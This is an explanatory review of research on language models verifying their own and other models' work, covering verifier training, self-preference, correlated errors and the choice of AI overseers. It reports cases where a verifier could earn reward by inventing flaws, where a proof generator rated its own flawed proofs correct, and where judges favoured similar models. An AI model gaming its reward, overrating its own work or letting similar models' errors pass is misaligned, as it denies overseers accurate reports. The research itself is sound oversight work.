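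In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of three small models, the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. One copy of each learned to solve maths problems, and another learned to judge its own solutions.

Both copies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two get a weight of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

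When the researchers trained a copy to solve problems, the program scored an attempt 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer. When they trained a copy to verify, they first had it write solutions, which the program labelled right or wrong by the same comparison. The copy then read a problem and one of these solutions, reasoned about the solution and judged whether it was right. It was rewarded only for this verdict, which scored 1 if it matched the label.

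The verification data had to contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Early in training, most of a small model's solutions are wrong, so it could earn most of the rewards by rejecting everything. Later, when most are right, it could do the same by accepting everything. With balanced data, it would earn only half the rewards either way. Chen and colleagues also dropped problems that the model never solved, since these were probably too hard to teach it much.

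### What solving practice does for checking

Some training builds both skills. In the experiment with invented facts, models learned to recognise a fact from the same sentences that later enabled them to recall it. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link in mathematics. They had each copy judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and measured how often its verdicts were right:

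| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

On average, learning to solve barely changed verification, while learning to verify raised it by 9.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that improving generation does not correspondingly improve self-verification. For the largest model, however, the gains from the two kinds of training differed by only 0.7 points. The effect of learning to solve could depend on a model's size, or the three results could be random variation around a small effect. Repeating each model's training several times would help distinguish these explanations.

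The table also doesn't test self-verification, a model's judgement of its own answers, because another model wrote the solutions. The main evidence on self-verification comes from tracking the 1.5-billion-parameter model while it was trained to solve problems. Its self-verification stayed largely unchanged, but its solving barely improved either. The accuracy of its most common answer across 32 attempts rose only from 52.2% to 54.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 22.4% to 23.4% on harder olympiad problems. This measure can hide improvement in single attempts, but if solving hardly improved, there was little reason to expect checking to improve.

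The 16.7-point gain from training this model to verify also calls for some caution, because part of it may come from correcting problems other than weak mathematics. Before training, the model's verdicts were right less often than a coin toss would be, so it probably had such a problem. It may have heavily favoured one verdict or failed to state its verdicts in a usable form.

A better test of whether solving practice helps checking comes from Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems until it stopped improving. On test problems that the original model had solved less than a fifth of the time, the trained model succeeded on 37.2% of first attempts. On problems the original had never solved in 32 attempts, it succeeded on 10.8%. The researchers then let the trained model revise its solutions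 using feedback either from itself or from the original model. Its own feedback worked slightly better. Learning to solve had therefore improved its checking, but only a little compared with the improvement in its solving. (This test measured whether feedback led to correct answers, which depends on more than the accuracy of the verdicts.)

Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at checking. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for its solutions, it misjudged more of the problems it could solve.

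### What checking practice does for solving

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the copies trained only to give verdicts solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and used much shorter reasoning. The table gives averages over six sets of maths problems, with length in tokens.

| Model size | Score after training to solve | Score after training to verify | Length after training to solve | Length after training to verify |
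|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens after learning to verify. The averages don't show that it did worse on some tests. It scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500 than the copy that had learned to solve, but 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition. Short reasoning may be enough for easier problems but not for the hardest ones.

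Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to notice when their reasoning was going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue them. The copy trained to verify reached the right answer significantly more often than the original or the copy trained to solve, so it did use some of its checking skill while producing solutions.

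Rewarding a model for correct verdicts also indirectly rewards it for solving problems. A model that checks maths answers by solving the problems again earns about 5 points more reward when it solves 10 points more of the problems. The labels depend on the reference answers, so the model still learned from information about which answers were right.

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it only on maths, then tested it on maths and five other benchmarks covering science, coding, general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following.

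| Training | Maths score | Score on other benchmarks | Length of maths output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 74.0% | 74.5% | 22,600 |
| Solving | 76.1% | 73.7% | 23,400 |
| Judging | 75.9% | 77.8% | 22,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 78.1% | 14,800 |

Judging practice raised the maths score almost as much as solving practice did, which supports Chen and colleagues' finding in a larger model. It also helped outside maths, where solving practice did not. But judging practice alone hardly shortened the model's output. The output became much shorter only when solving practice followed, so learning to judge does not always produce the short reasoning that Chen and colleagues saw. Duo and colleagues did not measure how well these models judged solutions, so their results don't show whether solving practice improves checking in a model of this size.

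Neither experiment proves that better checking caused the better solving. Duo and colleagues mention earlier work in which reinforcement learning raised scores even when the rewards did not track correctness. Training another copy of the model with rewards for random verdicts would show how much of the gain depends on learning to tell right from wrong.

### Training critique directly

A model rewarded for its verdicts learns whether its judgement was right, but sees no example of a good check. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supplied examples first. The large model Qwen2.5-72B criticised each step of a solution, then criticised it again, either by testing the step in a different way or by looking for faults in the first critique. It then merged the two critiques. The researchers kept only solutions for which the verdict from the second critique matched the human label at every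 step, which left about 4,500 worked critiques.

Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate these critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. Its score across six sets of problems rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after imitation and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 58.2. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a model cannot score well by accepting or rejecting every solution.

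The separate rates confirm that the critic became better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, not just stricter. On MATH problems, it located the error in 64.3% of flawed solutions, up from 23.2%, and accepted 84.2% of correct ones, down only slightly from 86.0%. On olympiad problems, it located the error in 52.3% of flawed solutions, up from 15.0%, but it also raised more false alarms, accepting 72.9% of correct solutions, down from 86.4%.

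People had labelled the steps in the practice data, but Yang and colleagues also tried labelling steps automatically. They cut a solution off after each step and had a model complete it several times. If most completions succeeded at every cut before a given step, and all of them failed from that step onwards, that step was probably the first error. Practice with these labels raised the score to 63.5, nearly as high as with human labels.

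The critic still makes odd mistakes. In one example from the paper, a solution claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ after division by 5 gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This fails at *n* = 0, where 1 × 2 = 2 but 2² leaves a remainder of 4. The critic tested the claim, approved it and rejected only the next step.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with other models also suggests that the kind of problem-solving a model practises matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, scored 20.0 as a critic, compared with 34.1 for the general version. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason at length, scored 63.4 without training in critique. These are finished models that differ in several ways, but models may learn checking habits from long reasoning that they don't learn from writing short solutions.

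In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as an "Explanatory Verifier", which compares two solutions, explains its judgement and rates each solution from 0 to 10. At first, it rated nearly every solution 10, and only about half of the solutions at each rating were correct.

To make the ratings informative, the researchers converted each rating *v* into a probability, *p* = 0.1 + 0.08*v*. The reward was log *p* for a correct solution and log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Rating a wrong solution 10 gives a reward of −2.30, while rating it 5 gives −0.69 and rating it 0 gives −0.11. The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the rating whose *p* equals the chance that the solution is correct, which means a 5 for a 50% chance and an 8 for a 74% chance. After training, the model used more of the scale, and solutions with higher ratings were more often correct.

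Learning to rate solutions barely changed how well the model solved problems. Its accuracy went from 77% to 78% on the 2024 AIME and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 AIME, differences that could easily be chance. This is less encouraging than the results from Chen and colleagues and from Duo and colleagues, but it shows that a model can become a much better verifier without becoming a worse solver.

### Whether the skill carries over

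Trained verifiers can judge solutions by models they did not learn from. Chen and colleagues' models practised on their own solutions but also improved at judging another model's. The 7-billion-parameter DeepCritic model helped a 72-billion-parameter model correct its solutions, which raised the larger model's score on MATH500 from 77.0% to 82.0%. Before training, the same critic had lowered the score to 76.2%. Garg and colleagues' verifier learned from solutions by Qwen3-8B but also helped choose among solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B.

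There is much less evidence that checking skill carries over to new subjects. The DeepCritic tests were all in maths. The Explanatory Verifier's feedback raised Qwen3-8B's coding score from 39% to 44%, but the verifier had been trained on code as well as maths. The feedback did not improve the coding score of another model, gpt-oss-20B.

Wu and Raghunathan's results in science are larger, but they show that a training method works in another field, not that a skill carries over. In this method, one copy of the verifier sees the reference solution, so it can find errors by comparison. A second copy learns to give the same feedback without seeing the reference. After this training on science problems, repeated feedback and revision raised Qwen3-8B's success on problems it had never solved from 1.5% to 21.0%. Without the training, feedback from the same model raised it only to 2.1%.

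Duo and colleagues found improvement outside maths, which is still the clearest sign of transfer between subjects, but that improvement was in producing answers. A more direct test would be to train a verifier on maths alone and then have it check code or factual claims.

### Training both skills together

If practice at checking helps solving, training one model in both might work better than training it only to solve. Chen and colleagues alternated between the two without adding training steps. Average scores rose from 20.2% to 22.7% for the smallest model, from 28.5% to 29.4% for the middle one and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the largest. Mixing both tasks into every step worked less well and lowered the largest model's score to 37.2%. Duo and colleagues also got more consistent results by teaching judging first.

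*V₁* (2026) found a benefit from training the two skills together in programming. Qwen3-4B practiced both writing and verifying code, with half its attempts on each. It did better than a version that practiced only writing, even when that version was trained for longer.

Joint training also keeps the verifier accurate as the generator improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed verifier made more errors as the generator improved, which fits the earlier finding that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. When the two learned together, the verifier's error rate fell and the generator did better on all five benchmarks.

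A model can learn to produce better solutions from feedback without learning to verify them. Wu and Raghunathan took a Qwen3-8B model that had stopped improving under ordinary training and trained it to revise its solutions after comments from a fixed, trained verifier. Its success rate on first attempts, with no feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier of two problem sets, while more ordinary training had no effect. Averaged over both sets, most of the gain remained when the model received only its own feedback during training, so practice at revising seems to have mattered more than having an expert verifier.

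The best-known large system of this kind is DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek built to write and check proofs. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so the researchers trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could still earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly but inventing its flaws. To prevent this, they trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score.

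The proof generator started from the trained verifier and learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. But Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to assess its own proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 24% of the reward on the accuracy of the self-assessment and the other 76% on the proof's score. A generator that wrote a worthless proof could still earn the 24% by explaining accurately why the proof failed, but it earned nothing if it called the proof perfect.

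As the generator improved, it produced proofs with subtler errors, which became new training material for the verifier. Experts labelled these proofs at first, but in the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced the experts entirely. The final model both wrote and checked proofs, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and checking each one 64 times. The result shows that one model can learn both skills to a high level, but it doesn't show how much learning to check improved the model's proofs.

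Later systems have adopted this approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that follows the same cycle of generating, verifying and refining, producing 128 proofs and checking each one 64 times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also mentions Aletheia, a research mathematics agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which has separate parts for generating, verifying and revising.

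*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends joint training to tasks that have no simple automatic check, in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills. DeepSeek reports that this makes the grading robust and reduces the need for human labels. Its description of the method does not compare joint training with training on one skill alone, so the direct evidence of transfer still comes from models of 30 billion parameters or fewer.

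## Checking one's own work and the work of similar models

A model can be too lenient with its own work, as the proof generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 was. A problem from *Mind the Gap*, by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), shows how. Weng earns $12 an hour, so she earns $10 for 50 minutes of babysitting. A model that treats 50 minutes as 0.5 hours answers $6. If the same model checks this answer by solving the problem again, it will probably convert the minutes the same way, get $6 and accept the answer. A model that converts the minutes correctly will reject $6.

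Suppose one model makes this mistake in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 10. If both check the answer of $6 by solving the problem again, the first accepts it 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The two models may still be equally capable overall, because the second may make other mistakes that the first would catch. A model's own wrong answers are unusually hard for it to check because they are the ones its reasoning leads to.

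### Measuring what a check adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and nine tasks. Each model solved the problems and also judged answers from itself, from other models in its family and from other families. The main measure was verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator's accuracy is *a*, the gain is

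*a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TNR)) − *a*.

The table applies this formula to a generator that gets 70 of 100 answers right.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (63 of 70) | 30% (9 of 30) | 87.5% | 17.5 points | 84% |
| 90% (63 of 70) | 80% (24 of 30) | 72.4% | 2.4 points | 69% |
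| 60% (42 of 70) | 10% (3 of 30) | 93.3% | 23.3 points | 69% |

The last two verifiers give the same number of correct verdicts, but the strict one adds almost ten times as much. It also rejects 28 correct answers, so the generator needs more attempts.

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict how much results improve when a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and pairings with a higher verifier gain did improve more. But the predicted improvement is an upper limit. If the generator always got the same problems wrong, retrying would not fix them, and the verifier could help only by leaving them unanswered.

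### Judging oneself, relatives and strangers

For their main comparison, Lu and colleagues used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, all trained beyond basic text prediction. Models that were better at solving problems gave more accurate verdicts overall, whichever model had written the answers, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families. Having models check their own answers produced the smallest gains, which did not grow with solving ability, while having them check answers from other families produced the largest.

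Part of this pattern would appear even if models judged their own work no more leniently than other models' work. A strong model checking its own work has to find the subtle mistakes that a strong generator makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. When a strong model checks work from other model families, many of the generators are weaker and have more room to improve.

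A fairer test gives several verifiers the same wrong answers, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) did with questions about medical images. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how often each generator's errors got past verifiers, all six models were significantly more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. This is good evidence that self-verification has a distinct weakness, at least in that field.

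Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the generator's and verifier's solutions were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the generator's. In cross-family verification, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A different measure, based on how predictable the verifier found the generator's text, gave the same result.

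The similarity of two models' solutions may predict a checker's leniency better than the models' family names do. For example, the DeepSeek models in this study were Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so checking between Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek counted as cross-family despite their common origin. However, two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, so similarity partly reflects ability, and the correlation does not show that similarity causes the leniency.

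### Models that check themselves while solving

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers. Their gains from self-verification fell, while their gains from checking other families' answers rose.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have less to gain from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. To test this, they searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

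Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and can catch half of those mistakes by checking. If it checks only after it has finished, it can find 20 mistakes. If it checks while solving, it corrects those 20 before answering. A second check will then find few of the remaining 20, because they are the ones its checking misses, even though the model is no worse at checking than before.

The explanation is plausible, but a word like "wait" does not prove that a useful check followed, and the comparison includes only four families. A stronger test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check helps more.

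### Why the gap can grow with scale

Song and colleagues had earlier reported that one measure of self-improvement grows with scale, which seems to conflict with these results. They define the generation-verification gap for a generator *f* and a verifier *g* as

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

*J* is the average quality of the answers, and reweighting means weighting each answer according to the verifier's score. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. In the babysitting example, the generator gives five answers, of which three are the correct $10, one is $6 and one is $8. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8. Accuracy rises from 3/5 to 2/3, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

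The relative gap is this improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. In the example, accuracy could have risen by 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%. For a whole test, Song and colleagues average the relative gap over all the problems.

With some ways of scoring answers, the relative gap for self-verification rose steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, but the ordinary gap did not. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if a small model's accuracy goes from 50% to 55%, its gap is 5 points and its relative gap is 10%. If a large model's accuracy goes from 90% to 93%, its gap is only 3 points but its relative gap is 30%. Verifier gain corresponds to the ordinary gap, so it can stay flat or fall while the relative gap rises.

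The two studies also tested different models. Song and colleagues tested base models from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen-1.5. Base models have had only the initial training, without the reasoning training that makes models check themselves while solving a problem. In Lu and colleagues' study, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. Both sets of results fit the idea that self-verification helped older models more, and the trend in base models may not continue in reasoning models.

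Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models of different sizes check one another's answers to school maths problems. With one scoring method, the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, raised the accuracy of the smallest model's answers by 24.9 points but the accuracy of its own answers by only 2.4. When the smallest model checked the largest model's answers, their accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

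### Tasks that gain more from verification

Verification helps little on some tasks, whichever model does the checking. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and Song and colleagues found that having it select among its own answers raised this by less than a percentage point. A model that has a fact wrong will usually also approve the wrong answer, and checking adds no new information.

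Sudoku is at the other extreme, since checking a grid is much easier than solving it. On small 4 × 4 puzzles, the same model's accuracy was 8.8%, and selection added 17.0 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although the prompt told them how to check a grid. A task that is easy to verify in theory may still be too hard for a weak model to check, because the model has to apply the rules to every row, column and block without a mistake.

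Lu and colleagues found a similar division, with 3-SAT logic puzzles, Sudoku and two sets of maths problems gaining most from verification, and questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge gaining less. Tasks that were easier to solve also tended to gain more when a different model did the checking, but there was essentially no such link when a model checked its own work.

### Picking the best of eight answers

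A model that cannot recognise its own right answers will discard many of them. An early study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a first one. In a 2026 workshop paper, *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on 86 problems from the AIME maths competition. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. At least one of the eight was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one for only 41.9%.

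The model had a right answer available for 47 problems but picked one for only 36 of them. Jain reports that this recovered 36% of the possible improvement. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single attempt, that accuracy was about 35%, and self-selection raised it by about 7 points. Majority voting did not fix these selection errors, since a right answer that appears once or twice among eight can easily lose the vote.

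Jain also claims that the shortfall grows as models become better at generating solutions. The evidence is a comparison of two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in which the stronger generator had the larger shortfall. The models come from different developers and differ in much more than ability, so comparing them cannot establish a trend. They also recovered fairly similar shares of the possible improvement, with Gemini recovering 43%.

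When another model made the choice, a stronger verifier raised accuracy by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences are only three and two problems out of 86, so they could easily be due to chance. But they agree with Song and colleagues' results for large and small verifiers, which come from a much larger test.

### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-verification might fail because a model repeats its mistakes when checking, or because it judges its own answers more leniently. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. Models that were better at solving the problems picked the right answer more often, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 on three sets of problems. They also preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly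 correct.

These correlations are weaker evidence of judging skill than they look. The researchers counted only cases in which exactly one of the two answers was right, and one answer was always the judge's own. A judge that always picked its own answer would therefore score well whenever it was a good solver. Some judges came close to always picking their own. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on competition maths problems and 73% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects.

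A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may mistake that answer for a correct one, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that merely can't tell which answer is right should make about as many mistakes as before. Across four repeated experiments, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared in this comparison.

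Some models still showed self-preference when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with this control. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 models favoured their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters and by 19.3 points at 72 billion. Several other models showed no self-preference. Long reasoning before the verdict, which Chen and colleagues had found helpful, gave inconsistent results. These results do not make self-verification safe, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer from anyone will also accept it from itself.

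Labelling a text as a model's own can, by itself, also change how the model judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same error into either the model's own answer or the user's message. On average, 14 models without reasoning training recovered from an error in their own answer about 36% as often as from the same error in the user's message. In the simplest case, a model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, but did not correct the same claim in its own answer.

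The models evidently had the information needed to correct these errors. Tsui attributes the difference to the examples that train ordinary models to answer questions, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the difference. But every answer in the test was wrong, so the test did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

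Models find it harder to fix errors they make naturally than inserted ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as though someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The inserted errors were often ones the model would not have made itself. With its own mistakes, a model may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong, or may reason its way back to the same answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new session, so that the model does not see it as its own output. Tsui's results suggest that this will help with some mistakes but leave most uncorrected.

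### Errors that different models share

Using a different model to check work helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

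Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, by about 2 points in the first set and 7 in the second after adjustment for other factors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies can be very similar. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

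Shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the measured accuracy of less accurate models, especially those related to the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched the grader's. It understated the accuracy of models more accurate than the grader, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

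Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same kind of bias when models judged written answers. They measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 80% instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just its final choice.

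Nine models judged answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the other models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. This can happen even if the judges don't recognise a relative's style, because a judge that works out its own answer and looks for a match will automatically favour models that make the same mistakes.

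Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two models' mistakes had differed before training. Among 130 models, however, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

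Newer models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. They calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges.

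| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each is wrong 8% of the time, when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because the errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of the three Gemini models. Frontier and small open models shared few errors, but a panel that included the small models did no better than the three best judges voting alone, because the small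 models were wrong so often.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues added random labelling errors to the test of their weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. But a judge that is wrong only 8% of the time makes few real errors, so even a few bad labels could account for many of its apparent ones. Bad labels could also partly explain why more accurate models tend to share more errors.

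Wrong reference answers probably don't explain all the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared errors. The study found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) did find this in models that read images, with an error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, but choosing a model from a different family still removed only a small part of the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading.

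Overlap in models' errors is much more harmful in some subjects than in others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer in 530 maths problems. They did so on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and four of those cases were genuine errors. In one, all four models calculated the energy released by a chemical reaction per mole, when the expected answer was per gram. Comparing their answers would not have exposed this mistake, and checking their arithmetic might not have either.

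## Choosing and using capable models as overseers

A team that needs an overseer will usually start with the model that scores highest on capability tests, reasoning that if it can solve the hardest problems, it should also notice when another model gets one wrong. This assumes that skill at producing content carries over to judging it, and that an overseer that judges better in tests will let fewer errors through in use.

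The first assumption is safest when the candidates differ widely in ability and the overseer can work out the answer itself, as with many maths problems. It is much less safe among models near the top, where most real choices are made. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the two best provers in Kong and colleagues' test, but GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. Of three models tested on charts, the weakest reader was the best checker, though a marking fault may explain that. A capability ranking is therefore reasonable for drawing up a shortlist of overseers but a poor basis for the final choice.

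### Why a better generator can leave as many errors

The second assumption leaves out the generator. The number of errors that get through equals the number the generator makes times the share the overseer misses, and that share tends to rise as generators improve.

Suppose a team replaces a generator that gets 40 of every 100 outputs wrong with one that gets 15 wrong, and keeps the same overseer. Suppose also that the overseer's true negative rate (TNR) is 68% with the old generator and 17% with the new one, the rates Zhou and colleagues measured for one mathematics verifier when it checked a weak generator and a strong one.

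| Per 100 outputs | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 40 | 15 |
| Flawed outputs rejected | 27.2 | 2.55 |
| Flawed outputs missed | 12.8 | 12.45 |

The stronger generator makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but almost the same number reach the user. The number of errors the overseer catches falls from 27 to fewer than 3, so a manager who watches only that number might think the problem has nearly gone away. At these rates, the new generator lets fewer errors through only if it gets less than 15.4% of its outputs wrong, since 0.154 × 0.83 is about 0.128.

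The team does gain something, because if the overseer accepts 90% of correct outputs from both generators, the flawed share of accepted outputs falls from 19% to 14%. But people also tend to give a stronger model more work, and more important work. If the team doubles the number of outputs, about 25 errors will get through, up from 13.

The error rates in this example are invented, and the pairing behind the 17% may be an extreme case, because the verifier and the strong generator came from the same developer. A better overseer would also help, but to halve the number of missed errors, it would have to reject about 57% of the stronger generator's flawed outputs. A TNR describes an overseer paired with a particular generator, so a team that upgrades the generator needs to measure the TNR again.

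### When a weak overseer is enough

An overseer doesn't always have to be as capable as the model it oversees. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They had eight models test one another to compare them on mathematics that people can no longer grade reliably.

Each model wrote and answered its own questions in 44 fields of mathematics. The other models could challenge those answers, and one successful challenge removed the question. The other models then answered the remaining questions. The model that had written each question either accepted an answer or wrote a critique identifying a specific fault. The two sides could argue for up to five turns each. The models not involved in the dispute then voted on whether the critique was right. If the vote was not unanimous, people decided.

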